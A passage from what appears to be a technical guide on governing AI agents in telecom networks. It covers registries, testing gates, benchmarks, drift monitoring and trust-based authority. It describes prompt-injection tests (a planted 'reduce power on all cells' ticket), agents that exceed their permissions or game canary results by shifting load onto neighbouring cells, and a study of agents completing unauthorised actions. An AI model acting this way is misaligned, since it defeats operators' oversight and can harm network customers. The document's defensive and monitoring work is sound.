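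To decide which data the agent may read, the reviewers need to know what each source contains and who can write to it. For example, engineers maintain the network map, but any customer can put text into a ticket. The agent also needs a rule for how old the map may be.

RFC 9222 offers two good principles for handling an agent's failure. If an agent calculates a setting that is out of range, the equipment should keep its current value or return to one known to be safe. An error should also leave the network no worse than it was before the agent acted. A diagnosis agent changes no settings, so its fallback could be the older software that groups alarms, with engineers doing the rest of the investigation. This works only if the operator keeps the old software running and the engineers keep practising diagnosis.

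Sun and colleagues give three reasons for withdrawing an agent: something else has replaced it, the service it supported has changed, or it has been inactive for a long time. Reviewers can turn these reasons into checkable conditions, such as 90 days without a task. It is easier to agree on the conditions before a team has built its work around the agent.

The length of the review should depend on the tier. Surapani and colleagues warn that heavy procedures drive people to build "shadow agents", which use tools but appear in no inventory. An engineer might connect a language model to the alarm system with a personal login, and the logs would show only the engineer. A copilot that searches manuals could be approved in a day with a one-page form, while an agent that changes routing would need a full review. Registration should also be the easiest way to get a credential, so engineers have little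 reason to avoid it.

Registration gives the agent an identity but no authority to act on the live network. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping identity and authority separate because an agent has to prove its identity before it can request access for a task. If the credential it uses to do so also gave access to network equipment, anyone who stole it could impersonate the agent and access the equipment.

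### A sample record

The design part of the record can follow TM Forum's *IG1412 AI Agent Specification Template v1.2.0* (2025), a standard form for specifying the design and functions of AI agents in enterprise software. The NGMN Alliance already lists a version 2.0.0 among its references. A specification describes the intended design, so the operator also needs a live record of the agent's current state. Each record should link to the approved version of the specification.

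Sun and colleagues propose that the live record contain basic inventory data and five elements that describe the agent: its responsibilities, runtime environment, behavioural constraints, domain knowledge, and tools and skills. The sample below uses invented entries for an agent that diagnoses radio faults, and adds the decisions from the design review.

| Part | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Identifier and name | RAN-DIAG-017, northern radio fault diagnosis |
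| | Source | operator's own team, with a supplier's language model |
| | Accountable owner | head of radio assurance, with the shift manager as deputy |
| | Domain and location | radio access, operator's northern data centre |
| | State | registered since 2 November 2026 |
| | Related agents | takes tasks from the cross-domain fault agent, may ask the core fault agent for evidence, may not create agents |
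| Five elements | Responsibilities | find the likely cause of faults in 1,200 cells, without choosing or making repairs |
| | Runtime environment | isolated container with no internet access, log store outside the agent's control |
| | Behavioural constraints | up to 40 queries and ten minutes per ticket, referral to an engineer if two explanations remain plausible |
| | Domain knowledge | network map less than 24 hours old, manuals for the installed equipment, one year of closed tickets without customer names |
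| | Tools and skills | alarm search 2.1, measurement query 1.4, change history 3.0, all read-only |
| Design review | Purpose | correct cause among the first three suggestions in 85% of cases |
| | Tier | analyst |
| | Components | exact versions of the model, prompt, knowledge and memory |
| | Fallback | alarm-grouping software and the engineers' queue |
| | Retirement | 90 days without a task, end of support for the model, or an approved replacement |
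| | Next review | 2 May 2027, or any change of component |

The record needs the row for components because the five elements describe the agent's job better than its construction. Two agents with the same five entries could still reach different diagnoses if one uses a newer model. Sun and colleagues cover components in a separate requirement, but an operator should keep them in the same record as the five elements.

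The operator also has to control who can edit the record. The NGMN Alliance describes an interface through which agents and their platforms can register and update profiles, including their skills, versions, availability and policy limits. It wants this information to be authenticated, current and auditable. An agent can reasonably report that it is busy, but it should not be able to change its own tier, owner or state. Only the people and systems named for each transition should be able to make those changes.

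Other agents need to see part of the record to decide which agent to ask for help. Agent2Agent, the general protocol for communication between agents, provides this through an Agent Card, which is a published description of what an agent can do and how to contact it. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents using the protocol need not reveal their plans, tools or prompts, and that how to validate the cards at scale is an open question. An operator therefore cannot build its record from a supplier's card. It should ask the supplier for the missing details and generate the card from its own record, so that an agent can advertise only the skills the operator has approved.

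### The missing framework

In August 2026, the NGMN Alliance found that detailed lifecycle frameworks for agents were missing. These would cover onboarding, testing and certification, common performance measures, continuous checks on agents in service, and schemes for giving an agent more responsibility after a qualifying period. The Alliance also found that standards appeared to neglect ways to audit and explain agents' decisions. It cautioned that its review was not exhaustive and that other organisations might already have closed some of the gaps.

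The main exception the NGMN Alliance named was TM Forum's AI-Native Blueprint, a project to help operators build AI into their systems, which "touches on" onboarding, sandbox testing and drift. TM Forum launched the Blueprint's first three projects in March 2026 (TechAfrica News, *TM Forum Launches First Projects of AI-Native Blueprint*, 2026), five months before the NGMN Alliance published its finding.

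TelecomTV's *TM Forum advances AI Native Blueprint* (2026) describes the three projects. One sets out how operators can obtain, run and manage AI models from different suppliers, including the models' lifecycle. Another does the same for data products, the organised sets of data that agents use. The third is a security framework for interactions between agents, with a policy language that software can read.

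An operator could use the model and data projects to manage those two components of an agent, and might express the rules for suspending an agent in the policy language. None of the three covers the lifecycle of the whole agent. For example, a model can pass every check in its own lifecycle while someone changes the agent's prompt or adds a tool. TM Forum also wants the Blueprint to describe capabilities and principles without providing solutions, which limits what operators can expect from the project.

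Accounts from the summer of 2026 vary in how much progress they claim. Google's Hawes-Hewitt (2026), in *Scaling autonomous networks at DTW Ignite*, credits the Blueprint and a related TM Forum programme with helping to provide practical guidelines that include lifecycle management. TM Forum's *AI Native ODA* is more cautious: it lists lifecycle management among the things that TM Forum's software architecture must provide and says that work remains. One of TM Forum's trial projects is building on the Blueprint to turn descriptions of business software into tools that agents can run safely. The project's lifecycle covers design to execution but not retirement.

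According to *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents* (Daws, 2026), TM Forum followed the NGMN Alliance's report by urging operators to limit agents' authority and verify their actions. Operators can begin with their own registry and rules for each lifecycle transition, but a supplier that sells the same agent to ten operators may have to satisfy ten different sets of rules.

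## Testing and first deployment

An operator can put a registered agent through increasingly realistic checks before activating it. The NGMN Alliance recommends the main ones, which are to test every agent in a sandbox before it joins a group of others, try proposed changes on a digital twin, and start the agent either under close supervision or on a small part of the network. The Alliance also reports discussion of certifying agents with "AI agent driver's licenses", but no agreed test for one.

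### The sequence of gates

Suppose an operator wants an agent to correct the handover settings between neighbouring cells. The agent gets no write access to live equipment until the canary deployment, the fifth of these six gates:

| Gate | What happens | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | Who signs off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | the agent works through recorded cases with known answers | wrong diagnoses, invented evidence, poor choice of tools | the effects of its actions, kinds of fault that nobody recorded | accountable owner, with a reviewer from outside the development team |
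| Sandbox | the agent uses its tools on emulated equipment, cut off from the network | misuse of tools, attempts to exceed its permissions, obedience to planted instructions | behaviour with real traffic and customers | security team |
| Digital twin | a model of the operator's own network predicts the effect of each change | overloads, lost coverage, harm to neighbouring cells | anything the model omits or gets wrong | engineers of the domain, who also answer for the twin |
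| Shadow mode | the agent reads live data, and software records its proposals without carrying them out | late or missing data, unusual tickets, disagreements with engineers | what its changes would have done | network operations |
| Canary deployment | the agent changes settings in a few cells | real effects on customers | rare events, conditions elsewhere, problems that appear only at scale | owner and network operations |
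| Wider release | the agent takes on more cells, region by region | regional differences, clashes with other agents | the effect of later changes to the network or the agent | owner and network operations, at every extension |

No standard prescribes this order or these signatories. The table extends the rule that activation needs approval from both the owner and network operations, so that the people who built an agent never approve it alone. A copilot that only searches and summarises can skip the twin and canary tests because it changes nothing in the network.

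If engineers test an agent offline by replaying last year's tickets, they have to remove everything written after each ticket was opened, or the agent may find the answer in the closing notes. They should also keep some cases hidden from the development team.

In the sandbox, engineers can create situations they would never risk on live equipment. They might let the agent's credential expire after it has changed one of two cells, or plant the instruction "reduce power on all cells" in a customer's ticket. They should then repeat the tests with a version of the agent that tries to break its limits, because a well-behaved agent never tests the software that is supposed to stop it.

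If the agent fails at a later gate, engineers can add that failure to the offline tests, so the next version meets it early.

### Benchmarks for network agents

Operators can also use public benchmarks, which run agents on emulated networks. *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (2025) introduces NIKA, a set of 640 incidents. It combines 54 kinds of problem, from failed links to competition for resources, with five campus and data-centre scenarios, four of which come in several sizes. Larger models were better at detecting problems but still struggled to locate them and identify their causes.

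That result dates from December 2025, and models have improved considerably since, so an operator should rerun the test with the model it intends to use. The distinction between detecting and locating faults will still matter, because an agent that is good only at detection can raise a useful alarm but may repair the wrong device.

NIKA has two gaps that later benchmarks try to fill. *FaulT-Bench* (2026) criticises NIKA and similar tests for always including a fault, so an agent can never earn credit for answering that nothing is wrong. It uses 170 free-text tickets, most of them counter-examples to the usual pattern, to test how agents cope with vague reports and with people who confidently blame the wrong thing. If 400 of 1,000 tickets come from customers whose own phones are faulty, an agent with write access that always finds a network fault could make 400 needless changes. *FaulT-Bench*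 uses a language model to grade the written diagnoses, so engineers should check a sample of the grades.

NIKA also does not test repairs. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026) tests them with a benchmark called CORNETTO. An agent receives a network with a faulty configuration and proposes a fix. Software then uses formal verification to check mathematically how the repaired network would forward traffic, and compares the result with the intended behaviour. An agent cannot pass with a plausible explanation alone, and the check can also expose a repair that breaks something else. The paper concludes that reliable automation needs software around the model to filter out noisy data, keep the necessary context and verify repairs repeatedly before anyone applies them.

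*NetConfArena* (2026) tests agents that configure an emulated network and respond to the results. It examines each agent's steps as well as whether the final configuration works.

Fixed test sets lose value once their answers end up in the training data of newer models, and their size is limited because experts must write each case by hand. *NetArena* (2025), apparently a later title for the benchmark NetPress, therefore generates new tasks, such as planning data-centre capacity and repairing a routing error.

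Tests on real networks are less artificial but harder to repeat. *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026) studied language-model assistance on a large demonstration network and reports that its results are difficult to reproduce because the network was temporary.

These benchmarks mostly cover campuses, data centres and routed networks, so a high score is weak evidence that an agent can adjust handovers between radio cells. The operator still needs offline tests from its own network.

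### The registry experiment

Test scores protect a network only if they determine what happens to the agent. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (Kang and Wang, 2026) describes a registry, built on an AWS platform, that let an agent advance only if its scores were high enough. The six agents in the experiment answered questions about human resources and employment rules, so the results are not direct evidence about network agents, but a network operator could use the same mechanism.

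The six agents used three language models: Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Amazon's Nova Pro. Kang and Wang ran each model once on AWS's managed service and once in a "bring your own" setup. All the agents had the same four tools, which returned mock data for looking up employees, checking compliance, calculating pay and managing leave.

Every agent started as a draft. To become "approved", it had to meet all of these thresholds:

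- at least 0.80 for faithfulness to its sources
- at least 0.90 for correctness
- at least 0.90 for accurate use of tools
- at least 0.70 for helpfulness
- a response time of no more than 15 seconds
- harmful output in no more than 5% of cases

To become "published", an approved agent had to keep meeting the thresholds over an unspecified number of evaluation rounds and obtain a person's sign-off. Each agent then received five prompts, 30 in all:

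| Agent | Correctness | Helpfulness | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, managed | 1.000 | 1.000 | published |
| Haiku 4.5, managed | 1.000 | 0.933 | published |
| Nova Pro, managed | 0.800 | 0.867 | approved |
| Sonnet 4, own setup | 1.000 | 1.000 | published |
| Haiku 4.5, own setup | 1.000 | 1.000 | published |
| Nova Pro, own setup | 1.000 | 0.833 | approved |

Four agents reached the published state. Kang and Wang held back both Nova Pro agents because the model scored 0.22 for helpfulness in longer conversations, below the minimum of 0.70. The five prompts did not reveal this weakness because each was a single question, but a separate set of nine multi-turn scenarios did. Network agents also need multi-turn tests, since a diagnosis usually takes several queries and an engineer may correct the agent halfway through.

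Nova Pro, the model that failed, was also the cheapest. It scored 4.48 on a measure that divides quality by cost, against 1.11 for Sonnet 4, so an operator that looked only at value for money would have chosen it.

The paper marks the managed Nova Pro agent as a pass, and the agent was approved, even though it scored 0.800 for correctness. Under the paper's rules, an agent that scores below 0.90 should remain a draft. A later table gives Nova Pro a correctness of 1.000 without explaining the difference. An operator should test its approval gates as well as its agents, for example by submitting an agent that it knows should fail.

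The registry also enforces an agent's state by hiding unpublished agents from other agents' searches. Software that already knows a hidden agent's address may still be able to call it, because hiding an agent does not withdraw its credentials.

Kang and Wang describe the experiment as a validation of the architecture that lacks statistical significance. Five prompts are too few to check the limit on harm, because the measured rate can only change in steps of 20 percentage points and so cannot be 5%.

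### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has the same unknown probability $p$ of failing each test, and one result does not affect another. The probability that it passes $n$ tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Engineers can then look for the highest failure rate that would still produce such a clean record at least 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

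This value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The last column applies it to 30,000 actions, roughly the number of antenna adjustments T-Mobile made during one storm:

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failures in 30,000 actions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 13,500 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 2,900 |
| 300 | 1% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 30 |

An agent that fails almost half the time still has a 5% chance of passing five tests in a row. Five passes therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 45%, though it may be much lower. For larger numbers of tests with no failures, three divided by the number of tests closely approximates this upper bound. Supporting a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests if the agent passes them all, and about 4,700 if it fails one.

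Grading with a language-model judge can be inexpensive. Kang and Wang paid about one cent per score and used ten evaluators per prompt, so grading 3,000 prompts would cost around $315. Building 3,000 realistic network faults, with the correct response to each, would cost far more.

The bound also assumes that the tests are independent, and network tests often aren't. An agent that misreads one supplier's alarms will fail every test that includes them, and a thousand tests without them will never expose the problem. NIKA has 640 incidents, but they come from only 54 kinds of problem. If an agent passed all 640 and they were independent, the upper bound would be 0.5%. If the agent always got the same result on every version of a problem, the set would amount to 54 independent tests, and the bound would be 5.4%. The right bound is probably between these figures, because the size and type of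 network also affect the difficulty.

Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. An agent with a 10% failure rate has about a 4% chance of passing 30 tests in a row. If a team tries 20 versions with this failure rate and their results are independent, the probability that at least one passes all 30 is about 58%. The final test therefore needs cases that nobody used to choose or improve the agent.

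Live networks also contain situations that the tests don't cover. Suppose an agent has passed 3,000 tests, but 1% of its real tasks are of a kind that wasn't tested. It might fail all of those tasks, so the upper bound on its overall failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. New equipment or a new model can suddenly increase the share of untested tasks, so the operator has to repeat some tests after release.

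The bound also applies equally to harmless mistakes and outages, so the operator should count harmful failures separately and set a stricter limit for them.

### How faithful a digital twin must be

A pass on a digital twin is useful only if the twin would have rejected a harmful change. Let $h$ be the share of the agent's proposals that are harmful, $c$ the share of harmful proposals that the twin catches, and $g$ the share of good proposals that it passes. The share of harmful changes among those that pass is:

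$$\frac{h(1-c)}{h(1-c) + (1-h)g}$$

Suppose 5% of proposed changes are harmful and the twin passes 90% of the good ones. The share of harmful changes among those that pass is then 1.2% if the twin catches 80% of the harmful ones, but 4.5% if it catches only 20%, which is little better than the 5% expected without a twin.

Engineers can estimate how often a digital twin catches harmful changes by testing it on changes they know are harmful, including those that caused past outages. Replaying ordinary changes is not enough, because most of them worked, so even a twin that approved everything would appear accurate.

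Past changes are still useful for measuring how large the twin's errors are. *From framework to scale* (Sambi and Weissman, 2026), a Google Cloud article, describes a twin that tracks the live state of the network and lets agents look up its state from hours or days earlier to find the causes of faults. Engineers could use the same history to recreate the network as it was just before an old change, have the twin predict the result, and compare the prediction with what happened.

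How accurate the twin must be depends on how close a change comes to a limit. Suppose the handover agent wants to move users to a neighbouring cell that should stay below 80% of its capacity, and the twin predicts a load of 70%. If its past predictions were nearly always within 4 percentage points, the change can pass. If they were often wrong by 15 points, the actual load could exceed 80%, so the prediction is not enough to approve the change. The same twin could still be accurate enough for a change predicted to bring the load to 40%.

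The detail a twin needs also depends on the change being tested. To test whether two routers can still reach each other, it must include their exact connections and configurations, but not the weather or the positions of phones. To predict the effect of a handover change, it must include where people are and how much data they use at the hour being simulated. An operator should therefore record which properties it tested on the twin. Otherwise, "passed on the twin" could mean only that a routing change leaves every destination reachable, with no check of whether the links can carry the traffic.

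Even a detailed digital twin can share the agent's mistakes if both rely on the same outdated inventory, so separate software should compare a sample of the twin's data with the equipment itself. Google Cloud and a partner offer an early agent to maintain such data, according to Sambi and Weissman. That agent would need its own tests, because its errors could affect every approval that depends on the twin.

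The NGMN Alliance wants digital twins and simulations to become a mandatory check on agents' behaviour and decisions. It also says the industry still has to define the requirements for these environments, so an operator currently has to set its own standard for their accuracy.

### Shadow mode and canary deployment in practice

In shadow mode, the handover agent receives the same live measurements and tickets as the engineers, but the engineers should not see its proposals until they have made their own decisions. Otherwise, the agent may influence the decisions it is being tested against. Engineers can later review the disagreements, since the agent may have been right.

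The operator sees only the results of the changes engineers choose, so it learns whether the agent's proposal works only when the engineers chose the same change. These are mostly cases where the answer was clear enough for both to agree, which can make the agent look better than it is. Engineers can try the agent's other proposals on the digital twin, within the twin's limits.

A short shadow period is also likely to miss rare events. If a certain kind of fault occurs at random about twice a year, a month in shadow mode has only a 15% chance of including one. Waiting for every kind of storm and outage would be impractical, so engineers need to recreate them in the sandbox or on the twin.

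The NGMN Alliance's supervised mode can serve as a step between shadow mode and independent action. An engineer approves each change, so the operator can observe the results without letting the agent act alone. The operator should count as agent failures any changes that engineers corrected.

In the canary deployment, the agent might change the handover settings of 20 cells by itself. Using only rural cells would limit the harm, but success there would show little about how the agent would perform in a city centre. A better sample includes several kinds of area but excludes hospitals and places with only one usable cell. The operator also needs a comparison group of similar cells without the agent, since a holiday or the weather could affect the number of dropped calls.

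The size of the canary determines what it can detect. Suppose 0.5% of calls normally drop. The operator needs about 86,000 calls in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 0.6%, using the usual 5% threshold for false alarms. If each of the 20 cells carries 500 calls a day, that takes almost nine days. Detecting a rise to 1% would take only about 4,700 calls in each group, or half a day. Calls in the same cell tend to fail together, so both periods should be longer in practice. Automatic rollback can stop a severe problem quickly, but a small deterioration may continue for more than a week before anyone can distinguish it from chance.

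Bilal and colleagues classify the canary and rollback rules as gates that the agent must not be able to bypass. The agent should not choose its own cells, end the observation period early or decide whether the results are good enough. The monitoring should also include cells outside the canary, because the agent could otherwise improve the results in its own 20 cells by pushing users onto neighbouring ones.

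Some actions cannot be usefully tried on a small scale, such as a routing change between regions or a restart of the only working copy of a core function. An engineer should still approve each of these actions, even after the agent has passed every other gate.

### RAN Guardian and MINDR

Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian is one of the few network agents with published results from live use. It is built on Google's Gemini models and prepares the German mobile network for crowded events such as Christmas markets. Deutsche Telekom's *Scaling Agentic AI for Self-Healing, Autonomous Networks* (2026), the announcement of a conference session, reports that the agent went from concept to live deployment in nine months.

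Deutsche Telekom already described RAN Guardian as "tested and verified" in February 2025, and it went live that November. Those nine months seem to run only from the first public announcement to live use, so the original concept must be older and development probably took longer.

Much of that time may have gone into fitting the agent into existing work. In a May interview with TelecomTV (2025), Deutsche Telekom's chief network architect, Thomas van Briel, said the hard part was running the agent alongside the operator's other processes and maintaining it properly. He also found that narrow, clearly defined problems made the learning period manageable.

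Geelen (2026), in *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience*, reports that RAN Guardian triggered more than 100 corrective actions by itself at Christmas markets in its first month. The earlier launch announcement, also by Geelen, describes a group of agents that divide the work into three steps:

1. One agent searches online directories and social media for public events, estimates their size and location, and checks the information automatically.
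2. Another assesses whether nearby antennas have enough capacity, monitors them during the event, and recommends measures if they become too busy.
3. A third carries out the measures, for example by reallocating network resources or adjusting configurations, and records the results.

RAN Guardian can therefore detect an event and change the network without human involvement. Geelen's announcements do not list the settings the agent may change or the limits on those changes. TelecomTV's *Deutsche Telekom outlines rapid progress towards being AI native* reports that the operator has a team to review its agents' actions but is happy to let the agents make most decisions. *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (Tomás, 2026) reports that the operator is keeping human approval for critical changes.

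Because the agent uses social media, someone could advertise a false event to make it move capacity away from where people need it. The sandbox tests should cover this risk. Engineers can plant false events and see whether the automatic check rejects them.

The published results mainly concern speed and volume. According to Geelen, RAN Guardian cut the time to manage a major event from hours to about a minute, an improvement of more than 95%. The launch announcement gave a smaller reduction, from roughly an hour to a few minutes. The agent also identified 237,000 events for 2026. These are probably public gatherings, since the agent compiles lists of those in advance. However, TelecomTV's *DT, Google Cloud expand agentic AI collaboration with MINDR* (2026) gives 237,000 as the number identified so far that year.

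The most detailed information comes from the February 2026 carnival season. RAN Guardian identified about 130 events and parades, each with more than 10,000 expected participants. The agent checked all 611 mobile sites serving these events beforehand and monitored most of them live. Only five sites reached peak load, and the agent adjusted them during the events.

These figures show that an operator trusted the agent enough to use it on a live network, and that it handled a large amount of routine checking. They are much weaker evidence of the quality of its changes. At carnival it had to intervene at fewer than 1% of the sites, and neither announcement reports how many adjustments improved service, how many were reversed by engineers, or how similar sites performed without the agent. Even if the first 100 actions at Christmas markets were independent and all succeeded, the failure rate could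 still plausibly be as high as about 3%. Van Briel said Deutsche Telekom can measure whether customers' experience at these events has improved, so the company may have better evidence that it has not published.

Deutsche Telekom is extending RAN Guardian to other European countries, starting with the Czech Republic and Croatia. Van Briel said it is very usual to try a tool in one country before using it elsewhere. Each new country needs its own tests, because the equipment, the spare capacity and the language of the event listings may differ from those in Germany.

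The successor, MINDR, is meant to diagnose and repair problems across the radio, transport and core networks. Its agents collect data from each domain, build a picture of the whole service and coordinate repairs. Before Mobile World Congress in March 2026, Geelen reported that Deutsche Telekom had designed, tested and verified MINDR and planned the first production releases for later that year. The company intended to use the Agent2Agent protocol for coordination, "subject to its availability". In October, Tomás still described increasingly autonomous networks as a goal for Deutsche Telekom.

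RAN Guardian's record covers a narrow task in one domain, so it provides only limited evidence for deploying MINDR, whose mistakes could affect much more of the network. MINDR therefore needs its own period in shadow mode before it can change anything in the transport or core networks. That period must include faults that cross domains and cases where agents disagree about the cause.

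## Operation: monitoring, changes of authority and updates

An agent that passed every gate can still get worse in service. Tests before deployment usually run for fewer than 50 turns, and *Agent Drift* (2026) reports that such tests captured only 25% of cases of eventual drift. An operator therefore has to keep measuring an agent while it works and use the results to decide whether to expand, reduce or revoke its authority.

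### What to record

An engineer who finds only "handover setting changed, 08:04" in a log cannot tell who wanted the change or whether anyone had authorised it. Surapani and colleagues describe each tool call with seven items. The first seven rows below give these items for the agent that adjusts handovers at the railway station, and the last two add the result and the cost. The entries are invented.

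| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Chain of delegation | shift engineer, supervisory agent, handover agent |
| Operation | update the handover setting |
| Target | station cell and one neighbour |
| Values | from 0 to +2 |
| Scope of the grant | these two cells, from 8:00 to 9:00 |
| Context | overload ticket, time, version of the agent |
| Origin of the evidence | load measurements from 7:58, ticket text used only as a reason to investigate |
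| Result | load down from 96% to 78%, no rise in dropped calls by 9:00 |
| Cost | 11 queries, 4 model calls, 38,000 tokens |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model processes, and suppliers usually charge by the token. Sun and colleagues also want the log to contain the original task, the information the agent received, its reasoning and any anomalies. For a high-risk change, they add the basis for the action, its expected impact and the person or team accountable for it.

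When something goes wrong, the tool results are the most useful part of the log because an engineer can run the same queries again, while the model's explanation may be fluent but wrong. Refused actions belong in the log too. Bilal and colleagues suggest tracking how often each check rejects a proposal and why. If the policy check starts rejecting twice as many proposals as last month, either the agent or its work has changed, even if no harmful command reached the network.

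### Which measures show drift

Sun and colleagues list the obvious measures: the share of tasks completed, accuracy in locating faults, successful tool calls, successful repairs and response time. An agent can deteriorate while all of these remain good. For example, a diagnosis agent might still find the right cause in 90% of cases but need 30 queries instead of 12. Its network map may be out of date, and the extra queries may be making up for that only until a harder fault occurs.

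An agent's reasoning can also change while its answers stay the same. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a framework for banks, proposes comparing an agent's written reasoning with a baseline of approved examples, at least 500 for the highest-risk agents. In a simulation of 17 agents, this monitor flagged the agents that had drifted and no others. A simpler way of setting the alarm level flagged about 90% of the healthy high-risk agents, so many false alarms that engineers would soon learn to ignore the monitor.

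The statistical problem is to notice a lasting change quickly without reacting to every unlucky day. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) connects it to change-point detection, a field that goes back to the 1950s. One of the oldest methods keeps a running sum. Suppose an agent normally fails 2% of its tasks and the operator wants to know if the rate has risen to 6%. After each task, the software updates

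$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is $\ln(0.06/0.02) = 1.10$ for a failure and $\ln(0.94/0.98) = -0.04$ for a success. With the alarm set at 4, four failures within 13 tasks trigger it, and so do five within 40. Isolated failures fade away. A lower alarm level would detect drift sooner but produce more false alarms.

A fixed set of tests helps the operator tell whether an alarm reflects a change in the agent or in the network. *PRISM* (2026) describes a system for customer-service agents that reruns its full test suite every day so that it can detect a change within 24 hours. If a network agent's results on the fixed tests hold steady while its live results worsen, the likely cause is new equipment or a new kind of fault. If the test results worsen too, the agent has probably changed. The operator should run these tests on a copy of the agent that includes its current memory,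 then discard the copy so that the agent cannot remember the answers.

### One action from proposal to audit

The NGMN Alliance groups its checks into those before, during and after an action. At the railway station, they would work roughly as follows.

At 7:58, the handover agent receives the overload ticket. An input filter checks the request for safety and validity. The agent then proposes a change, and an authorisation service verifies the agent's identity, role, permissions and current trust status. A policy engine compares the proposal with the operator's rules and service commitments, and a digital twin predicts the effect on neighbouring cells. A critical change would also need a person's approval or an automated certification. Finally, an output filter inspects the commands, because a sound plan can still produce a command with an invented cell number.

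While the change is under way, monitoring software compares the agent's behaviour with what it normally does, and enforcement points block any action outside the agent's limits. If the agent starts calling tools it has no reason to use, the software can contain the agent and restore the old setting.

The agent's authority may also change between approval and execution. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested five models on tasks in which the approval, or a condition attached to it, changed midway without notice. The agents could have discovered 14 of these changes with their own tools. Four of the models still completed an unauthorised action in 8 to 13 of the 14 cases, and the fifth did so in 6 of the 11 it answered. Operators therefore cannot rely on an agent to notice that its authority has changed.

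*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes numbering each version of an agent's authority. In one example, a trading agent places an order under version 41, and the agent's limit falls while the order is queued. When the order reaches the last checkpoint, the current version is 42, so the software rejects the order. The same check at the base station would stop a handover change approved at 8:01 if the agent lost its authority at 8:03. This check addresses the weakness behind the DynamoDB outage, in which a component checked a plan once and applied it much later.

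After the action, the operator keeps the full log and an explanation, audits the result and uses it to update the agent's trust status. An audit done too early can miss later effects. For example, load at the station might fall for ten minutes, but the neighbouring cell might then fill up at half past eight.

### Gaining authority

After a supervised or canary start, the NGMN Alliance wants an agent's authority to widen as trust grows. The best account of such a scheme in a live network comes from Microsoft's cloud. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes five trust levels, which are separate from TM Forum's autonomy levels:

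- At level 0, the agent advises and an engineer acts.
- At level 1, the agent acts after an engineer approves.
- At level 2, it acts by itself and engineers review the results afterwards.
- At level 3, it handles approved categories of incident without people.
- At level 4, it can also revise its own procedures.

Promotion depends on five measures: how many incidents the agent resolves correctly, how long it takes, how often it acts needlessly or wrongly, how often the system has to undo its changes, and how often engineers overrule it. The agent must meet the threshold on every measure for a minimum period. According to Malik, the system resolves more than 90% of well-understood incidents by itself, in minutes instead of hours. Fewer than 5% of its actions were unnecessary, and none of those affected customers. These results are strong evidence for gradual promotion on familiar faults. But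 another operator could not copy the scheme directly, because Malik gives neither the thresholds nor the minimum period.

The NGMN Alliance distinguishes performance scores from reputation. A performance score comes from measurements such as the success rate of an agent's changes. Reputation comes from a log of what the agent promised and whether it delivered, as rated by those who worked with it. A registry issues the result as a credential that other agents can check. Older results count for less, and an agent must reach set thresholds to gain access. Reputation is useful when agents from different suppliers have to choose partners, but it should carry less weight than measurements in deciding which agents may change the network, because a supervisory agent might give good ratings to a radio agent that is fast and polite but wrong.

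*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives exact rules for such a score. An agent starts at a neutral 0.5 in every field of work, and success in one field never counts in another. Without new results, its score moves halfway back to 0.5 every 30 days. For important decisions, the system uses the lower end of a 95% confidence range (the Wilson bound) instead of the raw success rate. For an agent with $n$ successes and no failures, this is

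$$\frac{n}{n + 1.96^2}$$

Ten successes out of ten therefore give a score of 72%, and a score of 98% takes 189 successes without a failure.

Good performance measurements should make an agent eligible for promotion, but a person should decide whether to promote it. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) describes an approach of this kind, which grants autonomy separately for each skill, measures how often people correct the agent over successive batches of work, and requires authorisation before each promotion.

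### Losing authority

Demotion can be automatic because a mistaken demotion usually does less harm than a mistaken promotion. Malik describes software that lowers an agent's level for one category of incident when its failure rate in that category exceeds a limit. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can go back to only giving advice.

In *AGENTCAP* (2026), an agent starts with a score of 0.8 and loses 30% of its current score with every anomaly, so three in a row reduce it to 0.56, 0.39 and 0.27. The agent loses permission to write after the second anomaly and goes into an isolated sandbox after the third. Each normal result closes 1% of the gap to a perfect score, so an agent needs 79 normal results to return to 0.8 after a single anomaly.

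Even under this strict rule, an agent that failed exactly once in every hundred actions would settle into a cycle between 0.85 and 0.60 and never lose its write access, however much damage each failure did.

A rule that demotes an agent only after a sudden drop in its score can miss a slow decline. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, simulated a policy that promotes an agent one level after three good readings in a row and demotes it at once if its score drops by more than 0.10 in a single step. The policy reacted immediately when the score collapsed suddenly, but in only 4 of 100 runs when the same decline took 5 to 20 steps. During these slower declines, the agent had too much authority for an average of 15.9 to 18.9 of the 20 steps. A slower policy that required three readings for both promotion and demotion reduced this to about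 10 steps. An operator should demote an agent after either a sudden drop or several low readings in a row.

### A 99% score after a major outage

Suppose an agent repairs radio sites remotely and makes 60 changes a month. Its score gives full weight to the latest month's results, half weight to the previous month's and quarter weight to those of the month before that. Over those three months, 179 of its 180 changes each restored one site. The other, made last week, sent a bad configuration to a shared controller and took down 200 sites.

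The results have a total weight of 60 + 30 + 15 = 105, and the failure accounts for 1 of it:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{104}{105} = 99.0\%$$

*SAFEFLOW* (2025), a protocol that adjusts an agent's access to sensitive information, gives 98% as an example threshold for promotion. By that standard, the repair agent would qualify a week after causing a regional outage. A month later, if it made no more mistakes, its score would be 99.5%.

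Now suppose the operator weights each result by the number of sites it affected as well as by its age:

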